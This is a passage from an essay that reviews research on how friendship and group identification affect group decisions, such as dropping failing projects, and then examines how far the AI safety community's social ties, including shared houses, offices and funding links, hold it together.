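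Friends contributed more in the social dilemma. In the escalation dilemma, friends whom the authorities had not respected were more likely than the other groups to commit more to the losing course. Friends whom the authorities had respected were not, so friendship alone was not enough to cause the mistake. Perhaps friends who feel slighted see giving up as a victory for the people who slighted them. This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because it depends on one of the four combinations of friendship and respect.

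Thompson and colleagues also measured how strongly members identified with their groups. Identification fell sharply after the social dilemma and rose after the escalation dilemma. People can apparently feel more united after discussing a losing venture, so a warm mood afterwards is poor evidence that they made the right choice.

Friends who argue about a project may benefit less from the argument than other colleagues would. *Conflicts with Friends* (Hood, Cruz and Bachrach, 2017) followed 120 teams through a four-month business simulation. It studied multiplex ties, in which two people have more than one kind of relationship, such as teammates who are also friends.

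| Kind of conflict | Between friends | Between non-friends |
|---|---|---|
| Over the task | No effect on performance | Better performance |
| Personal | Worse performance | Better performance |

If these results hold elsewhere, the second team would benefit from arguing about whether to continue, while the housemates would gain nothing from the same argument and could lose a lot if it became personal. Shah and Jehn (1993) had already proposed in *Do friends perform better than acquaintances?* that the effects of friendship depend on the task and the type of conflict.

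But there are two reasons to be cautious about Hood and colleagues' study. The researchers did not control who argued with whom, so losing money may have caused teams to quarrel. They also found a significant effect between non-friends but not between friends. This does not show that the two effects differ, because one may have narrowly passed the test for significance and the other narrowly failed it.

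The apparent benefit of personal conflict between non-friends is particularly odd. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026) combined 204 samples and found that teams with more personal conflict generally performed worse, with a correlation of −0.28 after correcting for measurement error. The correlation was weaker among student teams in simulations, at −0.12. Hood and colleagues may have found a real exception to this pattern, but it would take another study or two to make this convincing.

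### Commitment to the task

Commitment to the work is more closely tied to performance than liking is. When Mullen and Copper adjusted for overlap, liking was almost unrelated to performance, but task commitment still correlated with it at 0.23 across experiments and 0.20 across questionnaire studies. Those figures come from only 23 experimental results and 31 questionnaire results, so the doubts about Mullen and Copper's significance tests apply here too.

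In a much larger meta-analysis, *The team cohesion-performance relationship*, Grossman, Nolan and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion. Across 195 effects, they found that task cohesion was more strongly related to performance than social cohesion, which is roughly the bond of friendship. They attribute this to task cohesion being closer to what a team does. Questionnaires about how a team behaved also predicted performance better than those about members' attitudes. In some modern kinds of team, though, the measures further from the work predicted performance just as well.

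Group pride contributed little in Mullen and Copper's data, but it predicted performance better than Grossman and colleagues had expected. Few researchers have studied pride, so it is too early to conclude that it does nothing for performance.

Commitment may also result from success. Mullen and Copper looked at seven studies that measured cohesion and performance more than once, between 9 and 270 days apart. The correlation between cohesion and later performance was 0.25, while the correlation between performance and later cohesion was 0.51. The estimated influence of cohesion on later performance was 0.08, against 0.36 in the other direction. Mullen and Copper advise caution about these estimates, but the estimates still make it risky to conclude that a successful team succeeded because of its commitment.

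Even if commitment does improve performance, it may not improve decisions. In Mullen and Copper's data, the correlation between cohesion and performance was 0.54 in sports teams, 0.23 in military groups and 0.20 in other real groups. A sports team already knows its goal and how it will be scored, so its members do not have to decide halfway through the season whether the goal is worth pursuing.

Yuan and colleagues' analysis shows how misleading it can be to treat all kinds of performance alike. Across 211 samples, disagreement about the task went with slightly worse performance, with a correlation of −0.09. The result depended heavily on what the researchers had measured:

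| Measure of performance | Number of samples | Correlation with task disagreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness in meeting goals | 99 | −0.21 | −0.28 to −0.15 |
| Innovativeness | 35 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.14 |
| Decision quality | 8 | 0.19 | −0.29 to 0.67 |

Disagreement might help decisions, but the interval is wide enough to include harm. The evidence is stronger that disagreement affects decisions differently from effectiveness, since that difference remained significant when Yuan and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. A manager who looked only at effectiveness would try to reduce arguments about the work, and might make the team's decisions worse.

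Some of the apparent harm disagreement does to effectiveness may also come from self-ratings. Disagreement looked more damaging in studies where team members judged their own performance. People who have just argued may rate their team lower even if the argument improved its work.

Only 8 of the 211 samples measured decision quality. Researchers have studied what makes teams productive far more than what makes them decide well, so the evidence for task cohesion mostly concerns teams that already have the right goal.

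### When friendship matters

The effect of friendship depends on the group's task, and the evidence is much better for some tasks than for others.

| What the group has to do | Effect of friendship or familiarity | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Produce as much as possible | Helps | Fairly good: Chung and colleagues pooled studies of real friends |
| Find the best answer | No clear difference on average | Moderate: the same meta-analysis, although friends decided better in Jehn and Shah's experiment |
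| Combine facts that different members hold | Familiarity probably helps | Limited: Gruenfeld and colleagues and Leana found a benefit, but Flowers found none for friends |
| Judge facts that everyone already has | Strangers may do better | Weak: one experiment |
| Resist a mistaken majority | Friendship may help | Weak: two experiments with trivial judgements |
| Give up on a losing course | Friendship may harm if authorities show no respect | Weak: one experiment |
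| Use disagreement about the task | Friendship may remove the benefit | Weak: one study that did not assign conflict or friendship |

Real work usually involves more than one kind of task. Research teams need to produce a lot for months at a time, and occasionally have to decide whether any of it is worth continuing. Friendship could help a team produce more but make it worse at that decision. Because output is easier to see, a manager could reasonably conclude that the friends are the better team and never notice that they had decided badly.

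Groups may be able to adapt to this. Shah, Dirks and Chervany (2006), in *The multiple pathways of high performing groups*, argue that groups with strong friendships and groups with weak ones can both perform well if they use strategies that suit them. The housemates, for example, might rely on each other to get through the work but ask someone outside the house whether they should still be doing it.

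## How could friendship or shared work change a decision?

A group will usually drop a failing project only if somebody notices that it is failing and tells the others. In *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent* (2010), the psychologist Dominic Packer distinguishes between being able to form a different view and wanting to express it, and says a dissenter needs both. Friendship could interfere with either. Someone in a group of friends might absorb the others' optimism and never see the problem, or might see it and say nothing for fear of upsetting someone. Shared work could also keep people from seeing the problem, but it could instead make them examine the project more closely.

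### The cost of disagreeing

Groups can be unkind to people who disagree with them. Macmillan Learning's *Mitt Romney and the Social Psychology of Dissent* describes an old experiment in which Stanley Schachter asked groups what should happen to a fictional juvenile delinquent called Johnny Rocco. Two people in the discussion were secretly working with Schachter. One argued for leniency, as the others did, and became well liked. The other kept arguing for harsh discipline. The participants first argued with this person, then ignored them, and afterwards reported disliking them.

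Someone who annoys their housemates by disagreeing could lose friends and perhaps a place to live, while a student who annoys a few strangers for an hour loses very little. But old friends are less likely to fall out over one argument. Suppose that disagreeing with a new colleague has a 20% chance of spoiling a relationship worth 1 on some scale, and disagreeing with an old friend has a 1% chance of spoiling one worth 20. The expected loss is 0.2 in both cases. It is greater with the friend if the chance of spoiling that friendship is above 1%, and smaller if the chance is below 1%. So it isn't obvious in advance whether friendship will make people more or less willing to disagree.

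The laboratory evidence mostly suggests that closeness makes it easier to speak up. In the assembly-line experiment by Turner and colleagues, members' discomfort about raising disagreements averaged 1.64 out of 7 in cohesive groups and 1.99 in the others. But both figures were near the bottom of the scale, so hardly anyone in either kind of group minded disagreeing.

Groups don't always punish dissent, either. *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus* (Mellody, 2025) studied a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers judge who was in the wrong. When there was barely any consensus, comments that went against it scored 14% lower than comments that agreed. When the consensus was a little stronger, dissenting comments scored 34% higher, and at the average level of consensus they scored 28% higher. At the strongest levels there was no difference.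 Readers apparently welcomed dissent once some consensus had formed. But they were anonymous and had no stake in the answer, which made it much easier to upvote an objection than it is to welcome a friend's objection to your own project.

### Keeping quiet and being persuaded

When nobody objects in a meeting, everyone may be convinced, or the people with doubts may be keeping them to themselves. Psychologists call the first internalization and the second compliance. Janis seems to have thought that groupthink was mainly internalization, but McCauley's 1989 reanalysis of the historical cases, which Esser summarises, found both.

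McCauley judged that six of the eight decisions involved groupthink. In two of the six (the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam), some members publicly went along with a plan they privately doubted. In the other four (Pearl Harbor, the invasion of North Korea, the Watergate cover-up and the first of two decisions in the Cuban missile crisis), members sincerely accepted the plan.

McCauley divided the Cuban missile crisis, usually treated as a model of good decision-making, into two decisions. Kennedy's group first agreed quickly that the United States needed a tough military response. It then considered carefully what form the response should take, and chose a naval blockade. McCauley counted only the first decision as groupthink. The members' feelings for each other can hardly have changed much between the two decisions, so something else must explain why they took so much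 more care over the second.

McCauley concluded that the best predictors of groupthink were isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes one option, and members with similar backgrounds. Counting the risk factors doesn't predict groupthink well. Pearl Harbor involved groupthink with only three of the eight factors on McCauley's list, while the blockade decision avoided it despite having five.

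McCauley's analysis also suggests that compliance may be more likely when members have dissimilar backgrounds. This makes sense because people who think alike can convince each other, while someone who thinks differently may have to choose between arguing and keeping quiet. But there were only two cases of compliance, and the evidence for them may be unreliable because, after a disaster, anyone who took part has a reason to say they had doubts all along.

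Friendship could cause either problem. A housemate who sees that the project has failed, but supports it to avoid hurting the person who proposed it, is complying. One who has heard hopeful stories about the project at dinner for a year may sincerely believe in it. A secret ballot would reveal the first housemate's doubts, but the second would still vote to continue.

Leaders can produce compliance without any friendship, as those who announced a solution early did in Leana's experiment.

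### Making the same mistakes

People who talk every day may come to make the same mistakes, even if they all say exactly what they think. *Making better decisions in groups*, a 2017 review, gives two main reasons why group members lose their independence. They may have had similar experiences or seen similar evidence, or they may have adapted to each other's views by talking. In both cases their errors become correlated, so getting more opinions from the group helps less.

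The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that n people each make an estimate and the group takes the average. Let s be the standard deviation of each person's error, and r the correlation between any two people's errors. If r is 0, one person's mistake tells you nothing about anyone else's, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the average's error (the square of its standard deviation) is

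s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Each of the n people adds s² to the variance of the summed errors. Each person's error is also correlated with those of n − 1 others, which adds n(n − 1)rs² in total. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the sum's variance divided by n², which gives the formula. For independent people the variance would be s²/n, so a group with correlated errors is as good as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people.

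As an illustration, imagine nine researchers estimating how many more months a project needs, each with a typical error of 6 months:

| Correlation between errors (r) | Nine researchers are worth | Typical error of nine researchers' average | Typical error of a hundred researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 independent people | 2.0 months | 0.6 months |
| 0.3 | 2.6 independent people | 3.7 months | 3.3 months |
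| 0.6 | 1.6 independent people | 4.8 months | 4.7 months |

If researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average judgment of a hundred researchers is barely more accurate than that of nine, and less accurate than that of nine whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. However large the group, its average can never be more accurate than that of 1/r independent people, where r is the correlation between members' errors.

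Suppose friendship raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6. To make up for this, each researcher's typical error would have to fall by about 23%, from 6 months to 4.6. That might happen, because friends who talk freely can also correct each other. When the three detectives in the earlier example share all their clues, their opinions become perfectly correlated but also much more accurate. Higher correlation is harmful only when individual accuracy doesn't improve enough to compensate.

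These correlations are invented, and real friends might have different ones. The formula also assumes that errors cancel out over many projects. If researchers are always too optimistic about how long things take, their average estimate will be too optimistic as well, however independent they are.

Researchers can make highly correlated errors without being friends. Nine researchers who have never met may have read the same papers, learned the same method and looked at the same early results. Their estimates could easily be more alike than those of nine friends who work in different fields. Friends probably have more in common than strangers on average, partly because people tend to befriend others like themselves. But anyone deciding how much weight to give a group's agreement should ask where its members got their evidence, as well as whether they are friends.

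### Effort and attachment

People who care about their work may try harder and check more carefully. This can reduce their individual errors, but it does little about errors they all share. In the illustration with a correlation of 0.6, suppose all nine researchers check their estimates so thoroughly that they remove every mistake that only one of them had made. The typical error of their average would fall only from 4.8 months to 4.6, because the mistakes in their shared method would remain. They would probably feel much more confident, since they had worked hard and now all agreed exactly.

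The group's goal also matters. Turner and colleagues cite studies from 1954 and 1962 in which cohesive groups that aimed for high productivity produced more than both less cohesive groups with the same aim and cohesive groups without it. This agrees with the experiments in which cohesive groups did worse than others under a low standard. Cohesion seems to make a group better at pursuing its goal, whether the goal is good or bad.

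Commitment to the work could have opposite effects on a research team, depending on what the researchers want. Those who want to find out whether an idea works have a reason to look for flaws and to stop when they find a fatal one, while those who want to make it work have a reason to explain the flaws away. The two attitudes may be hard to tell apart in the first few months, when both involve long hours and a lot of enthusiasm.

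People can also become attached to a method. Someone who has spent five years mastering a technique may depend on it for their reputation and perhaps their next job. If the technique turns out to be useless, they lose more than a colleague who joined last month does. They may be as reluctant as the housemates to drop the project, even if they don't care much about anyone else on the team. Task cohesion could therefore replace the worry about hurting a friend with a worry about one's own career.

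### The group or the friends

Some psychologists think that identifying with a group causes the harm, and that friendship is blamed because friends often belong to the same groups. Hogg and Hains (1998), in *Friendship and Group Identification*, separated liking people as individuals from liking them as fellow members. You will probably stay in touch with a colleague you like as an individual after they leave, but if you like them as a member of the team, you may feel much the same about their replacement. Symptoms of groupthink were associated with liking people as group members, but not with liking them as individuals. This is evidence against blaming friendship, though it concerns symptoms of groupthink rather than the quality of decisions.

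Turner and colleagues scored groups' decisions. In their first experiment, the assembly-line one, the cohesive groups had names such as Barracuda and Rattler and listed what their members had in common. The other groups had no names and listed their members' differences. Half the groups of each kind worked in front of a video camera and were told they might be shown in training courses as a bad example.

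The average scores for decision quality, from 1 to 7, were:

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Group names and a list of similarities | 3.40 | 2.39 |
| No names and a list of differences | 2.32 | 3.87 |

Under threat, the groups with names averaged less than the 3 points they would have earned by choosing the most obvious solution, taking the slow worker off the job. Averaged over the two levels of threat, the groups with names scored 2.9 and the groups without them 3.1. An experimenter who ignored threat would therefore have concluded that cohesion hardly matters, which is what the 1994 meta-analysis found on average.

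Turner and colleagues explain this as an attempt to protect the group's image. People who identify with a group want to think well of it, so they defend its reputation when it is threatened. If they fear that the group will fail, they may handicap it so that they can blame the failure on something other than its ability. If this explanation is right, giving the group an excuse in advance should help, because its members no longer have to create one.

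They tested this in another experiment with 123 students in 41 named groups. Some of the threatened groups worked with synthesizer music in the background. The experimenters told them that the music would probably distract them and harm their performance, and put up a sign where the camera could see it. In fact, the music had made no difference in a trial with 40 other groups.

| Condition | Average decision quality | Average time taken |
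|---|---|---|
| No threat | 3.66 | 20 minutes |
| Threat | 2.17 | 26 minutes |
| Threat with music as an excuse | 3.68 | 29 minutes |

The excuse apparently removed all of the harm. Groups with the excuse reported feeling at least as threatened as groups without it, so it did not work by calming people down. The threatened groups took six minutes longer than the groups under no threat and still gave worse answers, so they did not do badly because they rushed. This is slightly at odds with the idea that they were handicapping themselves, because groups doing that might have given up early.

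These experiments support only cautious conclusions. In the last one, every group had a name, so it shows that threat harms cohesive groups but not that other groups are unharmed. Only the first experiment supports that second claim, and the members of its comparison group had just listed how they differed from each other. Thinking about those differences may have helped them come up with different ideas. If so, the results partly reflect the benefits of seeming different, and a neutral comparison group would have scored lower under threat.

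It's also unclear whether the names and lists created identification without liking, because they may well have made people like each other more. At first, members of groups with names reported no more cohesion than the others, which suggested that the treatment had created neither. Turner and colleagues then gave the same treatment to another 72 students and used two better questionnaires. The treated students scored higher on both, with 17.6 against 15.2 on one and 29.1 against 26.5 on the other. One questionnaire asked how much people liked the other members, and the other asked whether they would socialise with them outside class.

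Friendship and identification with a group are also hard to separate outside the laboratory. Turner and colleagues point out that asking someone to bring a few friends to an experiment doesn't ensure that they see themselves as a group. That may explain why friendship made no difference in Flowers's study. But in the experiment by Thompson and colleagues, groups of friends kept a strong sense of group identity through both tasks, while it declined among people who weren't friends. Friends who live and work together for a year will probably come to see themselves as a group.

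### Loyal dissent

Packer (2008), in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, argues that a group's most loyal members may be the first to criticise it, so identifying with a group may not always make people defend it. Members who stop following a group's norms may be trying to change them, which Packer calls dissent, or distancing themselves from the group, which Packer calls disengagement. People who care about a group have a reason to dissent when they think a norm is harming it, while people who care less can keep quiet or leave.

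In a short paper, Packer (2009) found that people who identified strongly with a group and privately thought something was bad for it expressed more concern in public, whether or not they expected others to agree. *Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) added four studies. In their experiments, people who identified strongly with the group were more willing to dissent than those who identified weakly after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals.

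Packer's 2010 paper on personality describes a larger sample of 145 University of Toronto students, which includes one of those experiments. Packer told them either that 84% of students there took a relatively positive view of plagiarism or that 84% wanted to limit free speech on campus. Some students then wrote how this opinion could harm the group, and others wrote how it could harm individuals. Finally, they rated from 1 to 6 how willing they were to oppose it in various ways, such as giving a speech or writing to a student newspaper.

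Among students who had thought about harm to the group, those who identified more with the group were more willing to dissent, by 0.31 points for each extra point of identification. Among students who had thought about harm to individuals, willingness was 0.15 points lower for each extra point, a difference chance could easily explain. If this applies to research teams, a devoted member might object that a plan will set the team back, but not that it will exhaust the person carrying it out.

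The students only had to say they would dissent, and they had just written down reasons why the norm was harmful. A group with a groupthink problem may never think of any. In another of Packer's studies, 33 students at Ohio State University joined what they believed was an online discussion of campus drinking, in which everyone else was in favour of it. About a third openly disagreed. Nobody had asked the students to think about harm to the university, and those who identified strongly with it were no more likely to object than those who identified weakly. The sample was tiny, but the result is what one would expect if loyalty makes people speak up about problems they already see.

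This suggests a way to reconcile Packer with Turner and colleagues. Identification may make people more willing to report a problem, while a threat to the group's image makes them less willing to believe the problem exists. Turner and colleagues measured the quality of the final decision, which depends on both recognizing problems and reporting them.

*The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* describes a conflict that loyal people may also face, between keeping a group stable now and changing it for the better later. In two experiments, people who identified strongly with their group were more willing to dissent than those who identified weakly when the experimenters had put them in a frame of mind that favours long-term goals. A deadline might therefore lead a loyal critic to defend the group instead, although the experiments did not test deadlines.

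Workplace evidence points in a similar direction. *Loyal rebels?* (2017) looked at constructive deviance, in which employees break their organisation's rules for its own good. Among students with jobs, identifying more strongly with the organisation was linked to more constructive deviance, but only when they saw a serious conflict over its norms. Among working adults, the link appeared only in those who felt uncomfortable. Loyal employees who are content with how things are going have no reason to break the rules, even if they ought to be worried.

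Status may account for some of this loyal dissent. *Voices of Loyal Members*, a recent paper on employees who speak up, notes that people who identify strongly with their organisation are likely to have higher status in it, which makes them more confident. A founder and a new recruit may care equally about the work, but the founder can criticise it without worrying about being excluded afterwards.

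### People devoted to a mission

Suppose the second team, the near-strangers who took their jobs because the work seemed important, learn that their project is in trouble. If the danger comes from affection between teammates, as experimenters testing Janis's theory have usually assumed, their devotion to the work shouldn't do much harm. They should find it easier to stop than the housemates do, because nobody's feelings would be hurt.

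People who care about the same cause tend to read the same things and learn from the same teachers, so their errors may be correlated even if they all sincerely believe in the project and feel no pressure to conform. They would rarely disagree, and hiring more people with the same background would make them more confident without making them much more accurate.

Whether attachment to the work distorts a decision depends on what the person is attached to. Someone devoted to the mission should want to drop a project that doesn't serve it, since the time and money could go to something better. But people often serve a mission through one project for years, and they may stop distinguishing between the two, especially if they gave up a better-paid job to do the work.

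On Turner and colleagues' account, a devoted team should decide reasonably well until someone threatens its reputation, for example by publicly attacking its competence. Its decisions would then get worse, even if none of its members are friends. On Packer's account, the most devoted members should be the first to call for a change once they believe the project is hurting the cause, while the less devoted quietly look for other jobs. If the less devoted leave, a manager might mistake the loss of some sceptics for greater unity.

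The two accounts seem to conflict over the effect of outside criticism, but which one applies may depend on the wording. "You people are incompetent" gives members a group to defend, while "This project is setting your cause back" gives them a reason to object to the project. Critics often say both at once, and neither Turner's experiments nor Packer's show which one a devoted team would respond to.

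## How much of the AI safety community is held together by friendship?

Many people in the AI safety community are friends with the people they work with, and some are also their housemates, partners or funders. The best evidence comes from the San Francisco Bay Area. Nobody seems to have counted these ties across the field, but they are probably most common among a well-connected minority. It is hard to tell whether friendship keeps people in the field or just comes with it, since people who worry about the same unusual problem would probably become friends anyway.

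### From forums to shared houses

Many early members found each other through things they had read. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers say his writings, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, helped draw them into the field, according to Celia Ford's late 2025 article in Transformer, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Until recently most academics considered the subject fringe, so a student who worried about it could easily have had nobody nearby to talk to. Such students could find company as well as arguments on the online forum LessWrong.

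*Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024) describes a few intertwined subcultures whose members find one another online and often end up sharing a home. Asked how he knew a friend, a cryptographer told Marantz that they had crossed paths for years "as part of the scene".

People outside AI safety live in shared houses too, though. Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* describes San Francisco group houses that keep minutes of their meetings and run leaderboards for chores. In it, the technologist Toby Shorin says such houses play a key role in forming the city's social capital. Some of the AI safety community's apparent closeness may therefore just reflect how ambitious young people live in an expensive city.

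The best-documented shared house is an earlier one. In 2017 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Amodei are a clear example of a multiplex tie, because they were housemates and future brothers-in-law, Amodei advised Karnofsky's organisation, and that organisation was about to fund Amodei's employer. Open Philanthropy also expected the "informal relationships" between the two staffs to help them communicate.

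The disclosure shows how close a few influential people were, but not how most of the field lived or whether those few became friends before they became colleagues.

Effective altruism brought people in by a different route. Shazeda Ahmed, who researches the AI safety community, explains in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that philosophy graduate students at Oxford and Cambridge started the movement. It now has local and university groups, conferences called EA Global, and smaller ones called EAGx. A student can join a group to meet like-minded people and only later decide to work on AI. By then they are already friends with some of the people who might recommend them for a job.

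### Shared offices

Offices that house several organisations work the other way round, since people come for a desk and may make friends there. Lightcone, the team behind LessWrong, opened one in Berkeley in August 2021 and closed it in March 2023. It spent about $70,000 a month on rent and $35,000 on food and drink, and some 500 to 600 people used the office, including guests and partygoers. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* reproduces the messages in which two of the organisers, Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, explained why they were closing it.

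Pace had made many new friends at the office, but he thought few new projects had come out of collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. He suspected this was partly because the office left out other parts of people's lives, such as socialising. This is one organiser's impression, and he didn't count the projects.

Habryka worried instead that the inner circles of the Bay Area community had become harder to ignore as money and status grew, and even he was anxious about being left out of them. He had also felt strong social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, and had given in to it. Access to the office therefore depended partly on how likeable people were. Anxiety about the inner circle is closer to group pride, because people fear losing their standing, which they could lose without losing any friends.

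Lightcone had planned to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn, an old hotel in Berkeley, but decided to close it instead. The inn is now part of Lighthaven, a gated complex of five buildings. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025) reports that rationalists regularly gather there with tech figures. People from many of the main AI safety organisations work at Constellation, another shared office in the Bay Area.

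London is the other main centre. Ford says that the field's concentration in London and the Bay Area blurs personal and professional relationships. But nearly all the detailed accounts of friends and housemates come from California, so they are weak evidence that colleagues in London also socialise outside work.

### Ahmed and colleagues' study

The best-known academic study of the community's social life is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Ahmed and four colleagues published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. An epistemic culture is a group's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping communities, interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction risks, have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community".

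The summary of a talk that Ahmed gave at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists the four sites they examined:

- online community-building, through forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

Their main claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group in search of like-minded people. The student reads the group's favourite books and forums and chooses a career to reduce risks from AI. The student then takes a job building language models at a tech company, but still reads research on the same forums in the evenings. So the people the student meets and the arguments the student finds convincing come from the same community.

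None of this requires anyone to be friends, though. The student could do nearly all of it alone with a laptop.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues saw close-knit networks and shared jargon as sources of the community's influence, and noted that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. That trust can come from friendship, but also from years of reading someone's work.

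In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) asked Ahmed about the community's insularity. Ahmed recalled people wearing effective-altruist branded clothes who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Ahmed told Overthink that this was already happening in 2019, among people from the Bay Area who were then in China.

These remarks are the most direct evidence that the social side attracts some people who have doubts about the ideas. But they are only anecdotes about effective altruists, and someone can like a community without being close to anyone in it. Ahmed's own impression is that people want somewhere to talk about these subjects seriously and without stigma. That sounds more like group identification than friendship, because any sympathetic member could meet that need.

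The study is a limited guide to friendship because none of its four sites is a house, an office or a party, where one would expect to see most of the friendships. Forums and prize competitions exist largely so that strangers can take part.

The study also started from the part of the field with the closest links to effective altruism. Ahmed and colleagues began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which dissolved when his company went bankrupt later that year. Even among the fund's grantees, Ahmed found computer science professors who treated the money as just another grant. Researchers who had never applied for such a grant or posted on the forums would have been even harder to notice. The field has also grown a great deal since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so the study is a better guide to how the community was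 built than to who is in it now.

### Personal contact in numbers

The best figures come from a 2024 survey in which effective altruists chose what had most helped them have a positive impact in the past 12 months, with no limit on the number of answers. The most common answer was personal contact with other effective altruists, at 42.3%, followed by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, at 34.1%. The figure for 80,000 Hours combines its website, podcast, job board and one-to-one advice.

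Another question asked where respondents had made a valuable new personal connection in the past year. The answers depended heavily on how involved they were in the movement:

| Answer | All respondents | Less engaged | Highly engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact helped them have an impact | 42.3% | 17.9% | 60.9% |
| Made a new connection through someone they knew | 30.8% | 16.6% | 41.4% |
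| Made one through a local group | 28.2% | 14.3% | 38.7% |
| Made one at EA Global | 20.1% | 1.7% | 33.9% |
| Made one at EAGx | 19.2% | 5.2% | 29.7% |
| Made none through any source listed | 30.6% | 54.5% | 12.6% |

These respondents are effective altruists in general, including many who work on global poverty or animal welfare, or who just give to charity. The published results compare them by gender, ethnicity, engagement and the year they joined, but not by cause, so the results can't show whether people in AI safety rely on personal contact more than people who work on malaria do.

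Personal contact is also much broader than friendship. A respondent might have been thinking of a close friend, a manager, or a stranger who gave useful advice at a conference. And some of the gap between the columns exists by definition, because the survey lists attending an EA Global conference as an example of considerable engagement.

New connections may be getting rarer. The share of respondents who had made none through any listed source rose from 19.0% in 2022 to 30.6% in 2024. About 30% of the newest members named personal contact as a main help, compared with about 40% of those who had joined long before, but this may just mean that newcomers know fewer people. Online forums now account for very few new relationships, and only 2.6% of respondents had made a valuable connection through LessWrong. Conferences, local groups and mutual acquaintances have apparently replaced the site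 as a way to meet people, at least among effective altruists.

An earlier question from the same survey, asked in 2019, comes closer to measuring close ties. It asked how many people in the community respondents would feel comfortable asking for help or advice. The most common answer was none, but 60.7% of respondents at the highest of five engagement levels said more than ten. At the next level down the figure was 13.7%, and among everyone else it was below 2%.

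Ties this uneven can make a community look closer than it is. In a field of 100 people where 20 have 20 friends each within the field and the other 80 have two each, the friend counts add up to 560, and the 20 well-connected people account for 400 of that. If you picked one of the field's friendships at random and interviewed one of the two friends at random, you would get a well-connected person 71% of the time, even though only 20% of the field is well connected. Reporters who find interviewees through introductions sample the field in a similar way, as do members who judge the community by the people they know.

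### Accounts from the Bay Area

Ford writes in Transformer that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the Bay Area without a handful of close friends, colleagues and lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. She reports that researchers, especially in effective-altruist and rationalist circles, sometimes live with, date and spend their time online with only each other.

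Her most detailed example is again Paul Christiano. After leaving OpenAI he founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project. METR has hired people who used to work for effective-altruist funders and career advisers. When Ford wrote, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Ford's criticism of the field's closeness.

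Some of the closeness is convenient. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Ford it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, once listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

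Ford, a reporter, based her description on judgement rather than a count, and she points out that other fields have similar habits. Academics so often have academic partners that the difficulty of finding two jobs at one university has a name, the two-body problem. A fair test would compare how many friends and partners AI safety researchers have at work with the numbers for, say, young doctors or physicists. Nobody appears to have done this.

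Better data on one part of the question does exist, but it is private. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* says that many staff members have close personal ties to the communities it funds. It requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relationships that might overlap with their work, including family, romantic partners, close friends and mentors, and to update the list at least once a year. An anonymous count from those lists would say more about ties between funders and researchers than all the published anecdotes together. (The policy covers every subject that Open Philanthropy funds, so its wording alone doesn't show that AI safety is closer than the rest.)

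The most recent first-hand account, from August 2026, comes from someone who spent the summer at Constellation on a residency programme. It describes how, in the Bay Area, you can work, live and eat lunch with AI safety people, go to an AI safety event in the evening, and spend the weekend with friends you met through the field. One colleague had picked up so many gestures and speech rhythms from other people that someone else could tell who had influenced him.

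The author is mostly glad of this closeness. It makes collaboration easier and an odd career less lonely, and a lot of good work probably happens because people live near each other. But living this way also makes it hard to stop thinking about work. One resident, who was already well connected, burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional path and withdrew from some AI safety work.

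That case is a small warning against assuming that friendship holds the community together. The person had plenty of connections in the field but became less involved anyway, and constant contact may have been part of the reason. Other residents felt isolated even though they worked in one of the most sociable buildings in AI safety, so sharing a building and a social calendar doesn't guarantee that people feel close.

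This account is based on one person's summer at an intense programme, and the author accepts that the problem may be smaller than it looks from there. The author also planned to interview people in the field that autumn and, where possible, some of their relatives, partners, old friends and former colleagues. Even a small study like that could help show whether people stay in AI safety because their friends are there or have friends there because they stayed, which is hard to tell from outside.

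### People outside these circles

Plenty of people work on AI safety without this kind of social life, or want to. One organiser in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 of them for about an hour each, then surveyed 37 people, of whom 17 already worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Thirty-six answered a question about how often they had felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career:

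| Answer | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Always | 2 |
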